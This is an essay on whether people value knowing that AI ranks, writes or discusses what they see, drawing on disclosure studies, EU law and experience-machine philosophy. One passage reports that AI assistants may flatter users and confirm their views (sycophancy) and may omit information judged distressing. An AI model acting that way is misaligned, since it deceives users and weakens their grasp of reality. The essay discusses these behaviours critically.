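# Whether People Value Knowing That AI Shapes What They See, Read and Believe

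## What an AI-curated information environment is, and how to tell whether people value knowing about it

An AI-curated information environment is one in which automated systems select, rank or filter much of what people see. Social media feeds are the best-known example, but search results, news apps and video recommendations work the same way. Curation in this narrow sense determines who sees human-made material without changing the material itself. AI systems now also generate a good deal of the text, pictures, music and speech that people encounter, and discuss it with them. Readers often do not know which of these roles AI has played in what they are reading. Some governments have begun to require disclosure, which means telling people that AI selected or made something. Whether people want that information, and whether they want it for its own sake or for what they can do with it, is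 partly an empirical question, but much of the available evidence is about related questions.

### Selection, generation and conversation

Imagine a nurse, Ruth, scrolling through a feed on the bus on an ordinary working day. She follows a few dozen friends and several news pages, and ranking software picks which of their posts she sees. *The Invisible Curation of Content* (Ávila, Ortiz Freuler and Fagan, 2018) reports an early experiment with six Facebook profiles in Argentina, all posing as 30-year-old women and following the same news pages. On average, Facebook showed them about one in six of the pages' posts. Different profiles got different stories, and none of them saw any of the pages' stories about femicide during the test. The one-in-six figure depends on how far a user scrolls, and it describes the Facebook of 2017. But Ruth, like those profiles, sees only the posts the software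 selects, and her feed doesn't show what was left out.

At lunch she reads an article about a coming heatwave on her local newspaper's site. A reporter, an AI system, or both may have written it. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) reports that an AI detector flagged 9.1% of 186,000 articles from the summer of 2025 as partly or wholly AI-generated. The rate was higher for weather stories and at smaller papers. The researchers checked 200 flagged articles by hand and found that only seven disclosed any use of AI. Somewhat under half of the flagged articles mixed human and AI text, and the researchers could not work out what part AI had played in writing those.

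In the evening Ruth asks an AI assistant whether she was unfair to her brother in a quarrel about their mother's care. This time she knows she is dealing with AI, but she doesn't know what the assistant left out of its answer. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* that a personalised system may leave out information it treats as too complex, distressing or irrelevant for its user. The assistant may also flatter Ruth and confirm what she already thought, which researchers call sycophancy when it comes at the expense of accuracy.

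So "knowing about AI" covers several pieces of knowledge, and they differ from one form of influence to another.

| What there is to know | Selection (the feed) | Generation (the article) | Conversation (the answer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| That AI is involved | Software ordered the posts | AI wrote some or all of the text | The other party is a machine |
| What it did | Which signals moved a post up or down | Whether it drafted, translated or polished | Which sources it used and how it weighed them |
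| What it left out | Posts ranked too low to appear | Facts and voices missing from the draft | Objections, alternatives, unwelcome advice |
| Whose interests it serves | The user's, the platform's, an advertiser's | The reader's, or a publisher's wish to cut costs | The user's, or a developer's wish for return visits |

European law deals mostly with the upper half of this table. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, in force since 2 August 2026, requires companies to tell people when they are talking to an AI system. According to *EU introduces world's first AI law* (Tridwip, 2026), it also requires a label on AI-generated text for the public, unless the text has had human review or editorial control. Ruth's newspaper therefore needs no label if an editor went over the heatwave story. For feeds, Article 27 of the Digital Services Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent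 and safe online environment*, requires platforms to state the main parameters of their recommender systems and explain why they suggest certain information. Neither article makes a platform or a developer list what a given user missed. A person might care a great deal about knowing what they missed and hardly at all about knowing that software was involved. Most experiments test only the second, by varying a simple "made with AI" label.

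### Caring about the source without wanting to know it

People tend to like a thing less once they hear that AI made it. In one experiment summarised in *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), 565 participants rated identical paintings lower on liking, beauty, novelty and meaning when the paintings were labelled "AI-generated". *Mind the Gap!* (2025), reviewing similar work, adds that people often cannot identify AI-generated content and disfavour it only after they are told that AI made it.

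Results like these show that people care about the source, but not that they value knowing it. Someone may dislike AI paintings and still prefer not to be told which ones AI made.

If a viewer assumes that everything he sees is human work, a steep drop in ratings after disclosure is a reason for him to decline disclosure, as far as enjoyment goes. Suppose a visitor to an online gallery enjoys a picture at 7 out of 10 when he thinks a person made it and at 5 when he thinks AI did (the numbers are invented). Half the pictures are AI-made. If the gallery doesn't label them, he assumes people made them all and enjoys each one at 7. Accurate labels would lower his average to 6, or further if he disliked AI pictures more.

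The answer is different if he already suspects that some of the pictures are by AI and rates every unlabelled one a 6. The labels then leave him no worse off on average. If he can also use them to skip the AI pictures, he gains, because every picture he looks at is now worth 7 to him. He dislikes AI pictures equally in all three cases, but the value of the labels to him ranges from negative to positive.

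People can also want to know about AI's role without thinking less of what it writes. Ruth might think AI weather reports are as good as a reporter's and still want to know how her newspaper produces its pages. Her rating of an article wouldn't show that she wants to know this.

### Final and instrumental value

Philosophers distinguish between instrumental and final value. A thing has instrumental value because of what it leads to, and final value if it is worth having for its own sake, or "as an end", as Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999) put it in *A Distinction in Value*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002, revised 2025) illustrates the difference by repeatedly asking "why is that good?" Helping people in need is good because it meets their needs, and meeting their needs is good, perhaps, because it pleases them. Eventually the only answer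 left is that the thing is simply good. That thing has final value, and the earlier ones derive their value from it.

We can ask the same questions of Ruth, who wants to know whether AI wrote the heatwave article. Perhaps she wants to know because AI articles contain more mistakes. That is a sound reason, since Russell and colleagues found hallucinated claims, meaning plausible inventions, 8.2 times as often in articles a detector flagged as AI-generated as in those it classified as human-written. She wants to avoid mistakes because she has to decide whether her mother can safely stay at home on Thursday. So far, all her reasons are instrumental. If a trustworthy editor guaranteed the forecast, she would no longer have this reason to ask who wrote the article.

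People may still want to know something when the knowledge has no use. The philosopher William Frankena listed truth, knowledge and true opinions among the things worth having for their own sake, and many people would agree with him. G. E. Moore proposed testing for such value by asking which things we would judge good if they existed "in absolute isolation". The most famous attempt at this kind of test is Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imagined device that gives people any experience they want while they believe it is real. An experimenter cannot isolate knowledge completely, but can remove its uses one at a time by guaranteeing that the text is accurate, leaving the reader no decision to make, and giving her nobody to tell. If she still wants to know, she may value knowing for its own sake. But she may also just find not knowing irritating and want the answer as a means of relief.

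The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument by Christine Korsgaard that a thing can be valuable for its own sake because of its relations to other things, rather than because of what it is like in itself. Shelly Kagan's example is the pen Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation. An identical pen would write just as well but would lack the connection to Lincoln that makes this one special. A letter of condolence may be like the pen, because it matters to a widow that her friend wrote it, apart from any comfort in the words. If an AI system wrote the letter, she has lost that whether or not she finds out, and a disclosure would only inform her of the loss. Wanting the real thing is different from wanting to know whether one has it, and the second want may be only a way of checking on the first.

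Surveys and experiments can show whether people treat knowledge as valuable for its own sake, but they can't settle whether it really is.

### Four kinds of evidence

Researchers can ask people what they want (stated preferences), have them rate something after a disclosure, or watch what they choose, either when they give up nothing by choosing or when they must give up money, time, comfort or quality. One small news study used something close to all four methods, and it shows how each can mislead. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) recruited 40 people to read short articles that ChatGPT had lightly edited or largely written. Everyone first read a batch without disclosures. Then one group saw a one-line notice about AI use above each article, and the other saw a detailed paragraph. The researchers analyzed data from 34 participants, because six later said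 they had missed or not read a notice despite instructions to read it.

When the interviewers asked which version they would prefer, 22 of the 34 participants chose the detailed one. Some may have done so because praising transparency makes a good impression, but the wording of the question matters more here. The interviewers offered two kinds of disclosure and no option of not knowing, so the 22 expressed a preference only for more detail over less. The reasons people give can be more informative than the preference itself. A participant in *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (2026) thought that an admissions officer should have the right to know whether an applicant can spell and structure a sentence. That is a good instrumental reason, because the essay is evidence about the applicant and AI help makes that evidence less reliable.

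Most readers in the news study favoured the kind of notice that went with lower trust. Trust in lifestyle articles fell from 9.9 out of 15 without disclosure to 9.2 with the detailed paragraph, while trust in political articles hardly changed. The preference and the ratings are consistent if caring about the source is treated as separate from wanting to know it. Ratings also have a weakness, because participants who can plainly see the label can guess what the experimenter is looking for and answer accordingly (Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues, 2026, *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*).

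Prajod and colleagues also asked their readers whether they would subscribe to the outlet. Half said yes after the batch without disclosure, and 28% after batches with the detailed disclosure paragraph. This was a free and hypothetical choice, since the outlet was fictional and nobody paid. Everyone read the undisclosed articles first, so boredom may account for some of the drop. Choosing to subscribe also reflects what readers think of the newspaper, rather than whether they value knowing how it was made. A button marked "how was this made?" would offer a free choice more closely tied to knowledge, but a click may mean idle curiosity, and a reader who does not click may simply be in a hurry.

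People seldom pay for what they do not want, so payment shows that a person wanted something, but researchers still have to find out what. Participants in the news study could spend a token, which they believed to be scarce, to see the original source behind an article. They spent more tokens when a notice disclosed AI use (0.46 per article with the detailed notice, 0.31 with none). Yet when interviewers asked why, 22 participants mentioned interest in the topic, 19 mentioned trust, and four mentioned the use of AI. Eight had spent a token because they had reached the last article. Refusal to pay is also hard to interpret, since a person may think the newspaper should provide the information for free.

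### Crossing the true source with the label

Most of the experimental evidence consists of ratings given after disclosure. Interpreting them correctly requires separating who wrote a text from who readers believe wrote it. Both change when participants compare an AI text labelled as AI with a human text labelled as human. Mitrevska and colleagues describe the problems with varying only one. Readers who aren't told the source form their own beliefs about it, which the researchers haven't controlled, and changing only the label on material from a single source doesn't show how readers would have rated material from the other.

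The remedy is a two-by-two experiment. Some participants read AI text and some read human text. Within each group, half see a label naming AI as the author and half see a label naming a person, so half the labels are false. The numbers below are mean ratings on a seven-point scale, invented for illustration.

| | Labelled AI | Labelled human | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI text | 5.0 | 5.8 | 5.4 |
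| Human text | 4.4 | 5.2 | 4.8 |
| Average | 4.7 | 5.5 | |

The source effect is the difference the true author makes, whatever the label. Averaging across each row gives 5.4 − 4.8 = 0.6, so these readers prefer AI's writing. The label effect is the difference the label makes, whoever wrote the text. Averaging down each column gives 4.7 − 5.5 = −0.8, so they rate text lower when it is labelled "AI".

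An honest publisher would print only the truthfully labelled texts. Among these, AI text labelled AI scores 5.0 and human text labelled human scores 5.2, because the two effects nearly cancel (0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2). A researcher who tested only those two conditions might report that readers barely mind AI, while another who put both labels on the human text alone would report a strong aversion to it, even though both had measured correctly.

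In this example, text labelled as AI is rated 0.8 lower than text labelled as human, whichever of them wrote it, so the average gap describes both rows. If the AI label lowered ratings only for human text, the average would describe neither row, and the researcher would have to report each combination of source and label separately. Without a third group that sees no label, nobody can tell whether the word "AI" lowers ratings or the word "human" raises them. Participants must also register the label. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026), which crossed source and label on relationship advice, had to drop 288 of 931 people from its first experiment because they could not correctly recall their instructions.

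Even a flawless two-by-two experiment measures how people react to a label they didn't choose. To learn whether they want the label, the experimenter has to let them refuse it. Suppose a participant reads the AI text without a label, assumes a person wrote it, and rates her enjoyment at 5.8. The experimenter then offers to reveal the author for a small fee. If she pays, knowing that the answer may spoil the text for her, she values the answer more than the fee and that risk combined. She might still want it for a practical reason, such as deciding whether to read more by the same author. The experimenter should therefore make the offer after the last text, when she has nothing left to decide.

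## The view that contact with reality is worth having for its own sake

A reader who pays to learn who wrote a text, when the answer can't affect any decision she makes, may only be curious, and little is at stake for her. Philosophers have applied a similar test to whole lives. They imagine a person whose life feels wonderful but rests on falsehoods she never discovers, and ask whether her life lacks anything. People who answer yes think that contact with reality has final value, meaning that it is good for its own sake to have true beliefs and real relationships and achievements, even when this makes no difference to how life feels.

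### Nozick's two machines

In *The Experience Machine*, a short passage in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) imagined neuropsychologists who can stimulate a woman's brain so that she feels as if she is writing a great novel or making a friend while she floats in a tank with electrodes on her head. She chooses her experiences from a large library, and every two years she comes out for ten minutes or ten hours to choose the next batch. In the tank, she thinks it is all really happening. Other people can plug in too, so she needn't stay outside to look after them. Nozick asked readers whether they would plug in for life, and he expected them to refuse.

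Nozick gave three reasons for refusing to plug into the experience machine. People want to do things, not just have the experience of doing them. They also want to be a certain sort of person, and Nozick thought there was no answer to whether someone who has floated in a tank for years is brave or kind. Lastly, many people want to stay open to a reality deeper than anything humans have built. He then imagined more machines to meet these objections, such as a "result machine" that produces in the world whatever its user would have produced. These also disturbed him, because they would live people's lives for them.

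Nozick changed some details of the machine in *The Examined Life* (1989). Friendly, trustworthy beings from another galaxy now supply it, so readers have less reason to suspect the operators. The user can stay in for the rest of her life without coming out every two years. This removes one objection, since some survey respondents refused the 1974 offer because those breaks would be depressing, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*. An optional random device provides surprises. Nozick also set aside the questions of whether we can know that we aren't already plugged in and whether the machine's contents might be a real world of their own.

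The 1989 version also states the question more exactly. The question is whether life in the machine would be the best life, or tied for best, not whether it would be better than a life of torture. Hawkins (2016), in *The Experience Machine and the Experience Requirement*, observes that people often miss this. Her students object that the machine might be a good option for a homeless orphan in a slum. They may well be right, but a person can agree and still think that the best real lives are better than the best machine lives.

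The stipulations isolate the question of whether anything matters to us besides how our lives feel from the inside. The thought experiment is an objection to hedonism, the theory that only pleasure and pain make a life good or bad for the person living it. Older objections usually pointed to valuable experiences other than pleasure. Hawkins gives the example of Sigmund Freud, who put up with severe pain in his last illness because the drugs dulled his thinking. Someone could accept Freud's choice and still believe that only experiences matter, by counting clear thinking as a good experience. But the machine can also supply the experience of thinking clearly, so if its user is missing something, it must be something other than an experience.

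In a later example that doesn't involve the machine, Nozick asks whether we would wish our children a happy life that depended on deceptions they never detected. Friends who praise their art snicker behind their backs, and a seemingly faithful partner has secret affairs. Few parents would wish for this. Nozick's explanation is that a person wants the admiration itself, and enjoys it because he believes it is real. Giving him a feeling of being in touch with reality wouldn't help, since the machine could produce that feeling too. By the same reasoning, a notice about AI that made readers feel well informed without informing them would not provide the contact with reality that Nozick had in mind.

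### From refusing the machine to the value of reality

Even if nearly everybody refused the machine, it wouldn't follow that hedonism is false. The argument is sometimes put as a deduction: most reasonable people value reality as well as pleasure, so reality is good for people in itself, so hedonism is wrong. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects this version because it infers what is valuable from what people value. Most people value wealth, but that doesn't show that someone indifferent to it is making a mistake.

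The better version is an inference to the best explanation, which argues that we should believe whatever best accounts for the facts. Weijers and Nicholls (2018), who are critics of the argument, set it out in detail in a talk. In outline it goes like this:

1. Life in the machine would feel much better than life outside it.
2. Most reasonable people, told to ignore their duties to others, still prefer reality.
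3. The best explanation is that reality matters to them for its own sake.
4. The best explanation of its mattering to them in this way is that reality is good for people for its own sake.
5. Hedonism says that it isn't, so it is reasonable to believe that hedonism is false.

Nozick's story stipulates step 1. Step 2 is a claim about people, and surveys using the original story mostly support it, though the answers change a good deal when researchers change the set-up. Step 3 fails if people refuse because they fear a malfunction or dislike change. Step 4 fails if they do care about reality, but for reasons that don't show it to be good for them. Roger Crisp suggests one such reason in a 2003 draft of *Hedonism Reconsidered*. Hunter-gatherers probably rewarded achievement with food and status, so their descendants might prize real achievements whether or not these make a life better.

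Hawkins raises a difficulty that is more directly about the wish to know. She says she would refuse the machine because she would never learn what happened to the people she loves. A guarantee that they would be fine would not comfort her much, since part of loving people is wanting to follow how their lives go. But she is fairly sure she would want to know even if knowing were bad for her. Her refusal is therefore rather good evidence that she wants knowledge for its own sake, but poor evidence about what makes her life go well. Whether people value contact with reality depends only on step 3, so someone interested in that question can leave step 4 to theorists of well-being.

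### Two lives that feel the same

When a thought experiment asks readers to choose between lives, worries about the future, duties and habits can affect their answers. Some philosophers therefore describe two finished lives and ask which was better for the person who lived it. The best-known case is Shelly Kagan's deceived businessman, which Weijers (2017) retells in *Has the deceived businessman been deceiving philosophers?* Two businessmen die believing that they had loving wives, adoring children, a thriving firm and the respect of their community. One of them was right. The other's wife was cheating on him, his children and neighbours were using him, and his partner had stolen so much that the firm was nearly bankrupt. Because both lives felt exactly the same, hedonism implies that they were equally good, but most people think the deceived man's life was worse.

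Crisp applied the same idea to the experience machine. In his draft, P writes a great novel, makes scientific discoveries, loves people and enjoys it all. Q spends her whole life connected to a machine that replays P's experiences. Crisp admits that most of us will "recoil" from calling the two lives equal. This admission carries some weight because Crisp (2006), in *Hedonism Reconsidered*, was arguing that philosophers should take hedonism more seriously. Lin (2016), in *How to Use the Experience Machine*, thinks the argument should rest on comparisons of this kind, not on what people would choose or say they value. He claims only that the machine gives us some reason to reject hedonism.

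Weijers and Nicholls object that choosing reality in these comparisons means giving up no pleasure. Suppose that both lives score 7 out of 10 for how they feel, and that a woman is 99% sure that hedonism is true. If it is false, she thinks, contact with reality would add 2 points (the 99% and the 2 points are invented). The real life is then worth 7 + 0.01 × 2 = 7.02 to her and the machine life 7. She should prefer the real one merely as a hedge against being wrong about hedonism, even though she is almost certain that contact with reality has no value of its own.

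Lin could answer that he asks which life was better, not which one to choose. A careful hedonist might call the lives equal and still choose the real one to be safe. Weijers and Nicholls reply that choosing a life, preferring it and intuitively rating it higher are the same in most cases. That is plausible for quick gut reactions, which are what these stories usually elicit.

They propose to fix this by making the machine life better than the real one. Suppose the machine life is raised to 7.5, which is 0.5 above the real life, and reality would add 2 if it counts. The woman should then prefer the real life only if she thinks the chance that reality counts is more than 25%, because 0.25 × 2 = 0.5. Her preference is now some evidence about her values, although it can't separate how likely she thinks it is that reality counts from how much she thinks it would add.

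In the essay *Contact with reality*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith accepts that choosing a real life over a fake one gives up no pleasure when the two feel the same. He compares Einstein's life with an identical one in which the data, the discoveries and the family are all fake. The real life may still seem better, he says, even if we make the fake discoveries and family life substantially more pleasant. If it does, insurance against a 1% chance that contact with reality matters can't be the reason for preferring it. People will differ in how much extra pleasure they would give up for the real life, and an essay can't show how much.

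In a more domestic example from Weijers, Jenny and her husband Fred love discussing their atheism. Fred secretly converts to an obscure religion that makes him a more attentive husband, but he keeps up the atheist conversations because Jenny enjoys them so much. She dies without suspecting anything, having been happier than if he had never converted. Whether she would have had a better life in an honest but more ordinary marriage is harder to judge than the businessman's case, partly because Fred means well and nobody is making a fool of her. Some of the pity people feel for the businessman may be a response to his humiliation, and would then be weak evidence about the value of truth.

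### The facts and knowing the facts

Hawkins (2015) points out in *Well-Being* that if the deceived life is worse, there are two possible reasons. Things may be bad for the businessman because his wife doesn't love him, or because he doesn't know that she doesn't. The machine story also combines both problems, since its user lacks the life she wants and doesn't know that she lacks it.

They come apart for the widow who hopes that her friend wrote her letter of condolence.

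| | She is right about who wrote it | She is wrong about who wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Her friend wrote it | She has what she wanted and knows it | She has what she wanted but thinks AI wrote it |
| AI wrote it | She lacks what she wanted and knows it | She lacks what she wanted but thinks her friend wrote it |

Both lives in the top row are better for her than both in the bottom row if only the facts matter, and both lives on the left are better than both on the right if only knowledge matters. Hawkins allows that a sensible theory might count both. Telling the widow that AI wrote her letter moves her from the bottom right to the bottom left. On the facts-only view, she gains nothing and loses some comfort, while on the knowledge view her life becomes better in one respect, though the news hurts.

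Kagan himself offered a reason to doubt that unknown facts can harm anyone. As Hawkins reconstructs his argument, a gain in well-being is a benefit, a benefit must change the person who gets it, and a person is no more than a mind and a body. A wife's undetected affair changes neither her husband's mind nor his body. Hawkins finds this somewhat persuasive when someone never learns what happened. If a stranger grants your wish and you never find out, it sounds odd to say that he benefited you. But she thinks the argument is less convincing about knowledge, which is a relation between a mind and the world. If she is right, the case for wanting to know is stronger than the case for wanting things to be a certain way even if we never find out.

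### Carlsmith's four questions

Carlsmith complains that stories about experience machines leave out most of what matters. Being plugged in doesn't settle how much contact with reality a person has. He asks four things about any machine:

- Is the user alone in it, or are there other conscious people?
- How wrong is she about the simulated world?
- How wrong is she about the real world?
- Does she know that she is in a machine?

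The answers can make one machine very different from another. Several people might plug into the same simulation and have real friendships there. Carlsmith also thinks that sufficiently sophisticated simulated people would plausibly be conscious. To ensure the user is alone, he imagines companions who are little more than cardboard cut-outs and vanish when she looks away. The machine tampers with her judgment so that she finds them convincing.

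A person may also be able to live in a simulation without being deluded about her world. Carlsmith cites a point that David Chalmers discussed in 2005. When someone who has always lived in a simulation thinks there is milk in the fridge, her word "milk" may refer to the simulated milk she has always dealt with. If it does, and the simulated fridge contains some, her belief is true, even if she is wrong about what milk is ultimately made of.

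Carlsmith describes a physicist who tries to discover the laws of her simulated world and gets even those wrong. The machine sends her reports of eclipses that its own physics would never produce, and data from a simulated particle collider that never ran. It also makes her misread the data and overlook gross errors in her reasoning. She is overjoyed with her grand theory, which is worthless. Her case is worse than being wrong about the number of socks in a drawer, because the point of her work was to find out how things are. Carlsmith calls such activities "reality-oriented", and includes among them mathematics, some kinds of religion and friendship, and even stamp collecting, if the collector would be horrified to learn that her stamps were fakes.

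In Carlsmith's own version of the choice, you learn that you have always lived in a machine, alone and deceived even about the simulated world. You can stay and forget what you learned. Or you can leave for good, for a real world with a somewhat worse balance of pleasure and pain, where you can't do much to help anyone but can make real friends and learn what is true. Since you already live in the machine, any attachment to the familiar favours staying. Carlsmith says that in many moods he clearly prefers to leave, at least when the difference in pleasure is moderate. He would hesitate if life outside meant something like permanent low-grade depression.

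Carlsmith admits that he isn't trying to describe the choice neutrally, and his warm phrases about real skies are part of what makes the story persuasive. The imposed errors of reasoning also make the case harder to interpret, because a person might leave to gain control of her own mind, whatever she thinks of false beliefs. Carlsmith grants that the story works without these errors, and anyone using it to test the value of truth would do better to leave them out.

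Carlsmith also claims less than Nozick, who held that connection to reality is important "whether or not we desire it". Carlsmith argues only that caring about it is legitimate and sensible, not that anyone is obliged to. If someone offers you a button that will make you believe a more entertaining false history of Rome, you can decline simply because you want to know what happened there, without first proving that the truth will raise your well-being. But Carlsmith has a friend who would happily enter a machine once the world's problems were solved, and he is glad for the friend to have the chance, assuming the friend would still want it after ideal reflection.

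Because his claim is modest, he doesn't need to show that reality is good for everyone, so his position avoids the problem with step 4. But he also has no argument against a person who, fully informed, prefers the pleasant falsehood. He asks only that when someone is committed to reality, other people give that commitment a lot of weight.

### Feeds, articles and companions

The four questions also apply to cases of AI influence more ordinary than an experience machine, such as Ruth's feed and the heatwave story. Her neighbour Tom, also invented, is a widower who spends his evenings talking to an AI companion, a chatbot designed for lasting friendship or romance, and he knows that it is AI.

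| | Ruth's ranked feed | An AI-written article | Tom's companion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is anyone else there? | Yes, her friends wrote the posts | Real people may appear in the story, but no reporter wrote it | Nobody, if the system has no experiences |
| How wrong are they about what is in front of them? | Not very, if the posts are honest | Wrong about the author, if Ruth assumes a reporter | Not very, unless Tom thinks that it loves him |
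| How wrong are they about the wider world? | Perhaps very, if she takes the feed for a fair sample | It depends on the article's accuracy | It depends on what the companion tells him |
| Do they know their situation? | Partly, since she can't see how the software chose | Often not, without a disclosure | Yes |

The feed can mislead Ruth even if every sentence it shows her is true. The Argentine test profiles saw none of the news pages' stories about femicide. A user in the same position might have believed only true things about the posts she read and still thought that the pages had ignored the subject. With the heatwave article, Ruth is wrong about who told her the forecast, even if the forecast is right and she has a true belief about Thursday's weather.

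Tom is nearly the opposite of Carlsmith's physicist, because he isn't deceived about what he is talking to. Chalmers's point suggests that some of his everyday beliefs about the companion are true. If he thinks it remembered his late wife's name, he is right as long as the software stored and retrieved the name, but he is probably wrong if he thinks it missed him while he was away. Even if he avoided every such mistake, there might still be nobody at the other end who cares about him. People disagree about whether an AI system could have experiences, and anyone who thinks Tom's companion might have them should leave its first cell open.

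"Contact with reality" includes at least accurate belief, real relationships, and knowledge of one's situation. Knowing one's situation is a kind of accurate belief, but it is worth separating because it concerns where one's other beliefs come from. Ruth can understand her situation and still be badly wrong about the news, or be right about the weather without that understanding. Real achievement, the subject of Nozick's first complaint, would need a separate example, such as a student who hands in an essay that an AI system wrote.

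A person may value one of these parts and care little about the rest. Ruth might insist on accurate news and be indifferent to who writes it. Tom might want to be told the truth about his companion and be content with its company once he knows. The parts also call for different remedies. A label on the article would tell Ruth more about her situation but would not correct a wrong forecast. A better ranking system could give her a fairer picture of the news even if she never learned how it worked. Tom already knows what his companion is, so a reminder on his screen would add little. If he still misses having someone there, he needs another person.

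## The view that knowing is only a means, and the view that it can do harm

People who see no value in contact with reality for its own sake may still want to know when AI is involved. Suppose Ruth asks her AI assistant to recommend a home-care agency for her mother. She wants to know whether the advice is accurate, whether an agency paid for the recommendation, and who is responsible if the care is poor. On the instrumental view, people only have reasons of this kind for wanting to know about AI's involvement. If the advice were certain to be good and honest, and a named person were responsible for it, Ruth would lose nothing by never learning that it came from an AI system.

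On this view disclosure still matters, but some disclosures are more useful than others. To judge accuracy, Ruth needs to know how often the assistant gets such things wrong. To resist manipulation she needs to know who is paying, and to complain she needs a name and address. A "made with AI" label gives her none of these. The view also fits the exemption in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act for text that has had human review or editorial control, because an editor can check the facts and take responsibility for the text. Someone who values knowing who wrote a text for its own sake would have no reason to accept the exemption.

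### Why reality might seem to matter for its own sake

Anyone who holds the instrumental view has to explain why most people refuse Nozick's experience machine, where the truth would be of no use to them. Hedonists have the same problem. They believe, as Crisp puts it in *Hedonism, the Experience Machine, and Virtual Reality*, that a pleasure is good only because it is pleasant, so being based on a mistake doesn't make it worse.

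Silverstein (2000), in *In Defense of Happiness*, defends the hedonist view. He grants that people care about more than how their lives feel, but he thinks Nozick's argument moves without justification from what matters to people to what is good for them. To show that the two can differ, he imagines that tobacco companies have put a chemical in cigarettes that makes nearly everyone crave smoking for its own sake. Smoking gives these people no pleasure, but they care about nothing else and turn down a cure. Yet it is hard to believe that smoking makes their lives go well.

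Silverstein then describes how people might come to care about truth, drawing on the philosophers Richard Brandt and Peter Railton. Being deceived nearly always leads to suffering, so we learn to dislike deception, and eventually we dislike it even when it would do us no harm. John Stuart Mill thought people come to love money in much the same way, first for what it buys and then for itself. Silverstein also cites the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick's observation that people who pursue only their own happiness tend to miss it. Experience therefore teaches us to care more about friends and truth than about happiness. The machine is a rare case in which pursuing happiness directly would work, but we judge it using habits we formed in ordinary life, where that approach tends to fail.

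Crisp's suggestion about hunter-gatherers is similar, except that the learning takes place over generations. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, who defend Sidgwick's hedonism in *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014), also doubt that refusing the machine shows what is good for us. Sidgwick had argued that people ordinarily praise knowledge roughly in proportion to the happiness it brings, as we would expect if its value came from that happiness.

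The main objection, set out in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that Silverstein's account depends on psychological hedonism, the theory that pleasure is all that ultimately motivates us. The refusals are evidence against that theory, because people who refuse are turning down the more pleasant option. A defender has to say that these people unconsciously want pleasure while consciously choosing less of it, which nobody has shown.

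I don't think this is quite fair to Silverstein. He is explaining where desires come from, not what they are for, and he says that happiness needn't be their only source.

But a weaker version of Silverstein's claim gives less support to hedonism. A father may have come to love his children partly because they made him happy, but it doesn't follow that their welfare matters only as a source of happiness. Likewise, people who first wanted the truth because they feared getting hurt can come to want it for its own sake. Silverstein accepts that people have such desires and denies only that satisfying them makes people better off, so his argument allows that people value knowing for its own sake.

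A more modest version of the explanation is easier to accept. The thought of plugging in is unpleasant, and people may refuse in order to avoid that feeling, just as some people avoid the dentist even though they would benefit from going. Nozick told readers to disregard a few moments of distress, but they probably can't. How much of the refusal this explains is an empirical question.

Silverstein's account also implies that people's attachment to reality could fade. He says that if philosophy kept making him miserable, he would eventually stop wanting to do it. By the same reasoning, people who grew up among pleasant falsehoods that never hurt them might care less about the truth than people do now.

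### What knowledge is worth in a decision

Economists measure the instrumental value of a piece of knowledge by comparing two choices:

*value of information = expected payoff of choosing after learning − expected payoff of choosing before learning*

An expected payoff is an average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose there is a 0.3 probability that the assistant's advice to Ruth is slanted towards an agency that pays for recommendations. Following the advice is worth +10 to her if it is sound and −15 if it is slanted, while ignoring it is worth 0. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

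| What Ruth does | Sound advice (0.7) | Slanted advice (0.3) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always ignores it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always follows it | +10 | −15 | 2.5 |
| Finds out first, then follows only sound advice | +10 | 0 | 7 |

If she can't find out, she should follow the advice, because her expected gain is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 15 = 2.5, which is better than nothing. If she can find out, her expected gain is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. Knowing is therefore worth 7 − 2.5 = 4.5, all of it from avoiding bad agencies.

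Knowledge that changes no decision has no instrumental value. If even the paying agency were better than Ruth's present arrangements, worth +2, she would follow the advice with or without the knowledge, and her expected value would be 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6 in both cases.

A label showing only that AI wrote a recommendation is usually worth less than knowing whether it is slanted. Suppose Ruth uses a website where AI wrote 90% of the slanted recommendations and 40% of the sound ones. With labels, she does best to ignore the AI-written recommendations and follow the rest, for an expected value of 0.7 × 0.6 × 10 − 0.3 × 0.1 × 15 = 3.75. Her expected value without labels is 2.5, so the labels are worth 1.25. If AI wrote 60% of the sound recommendations instead, she would do slightly better to follow even the labelled ones, and the labels would be worth nothing. Labels can therefore lose their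 practical value as more honest writers use AI, even if slanted advice is just as harmful as before.

The formula leaves out how it feels to learn the answer. If disclosure reduces Ruth's enjoyment of talking to her assistant by 5 units, knowledge worth 4.5 leaves her 0.5 worse off. If she also values knowing for its own sake, by an amount F, the total is 4.5 − 5 + F, so she should want to know if F is more than 0.5. If the knowledge changed no decision, F would have to be more than 5. Her choice depends only on the total, so a researcher who wants to measure F has to remove the other two terms or measure them separately.

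### Why people seek or avoid information

An ideally rational person who cared only about making good decisions would never refuse free information, because she could always ignore it. In *Would You Want to Know?*, Sharot and Sunstein (2020) argue that real people also consider how information will make them feel (its hedonic utility) and how it will change their understanding of themselves and the world (its cognitive utility). Either of these, like the information's usefulness for decisions (its instrumental utility), can be a reason to seek it or avoid it.

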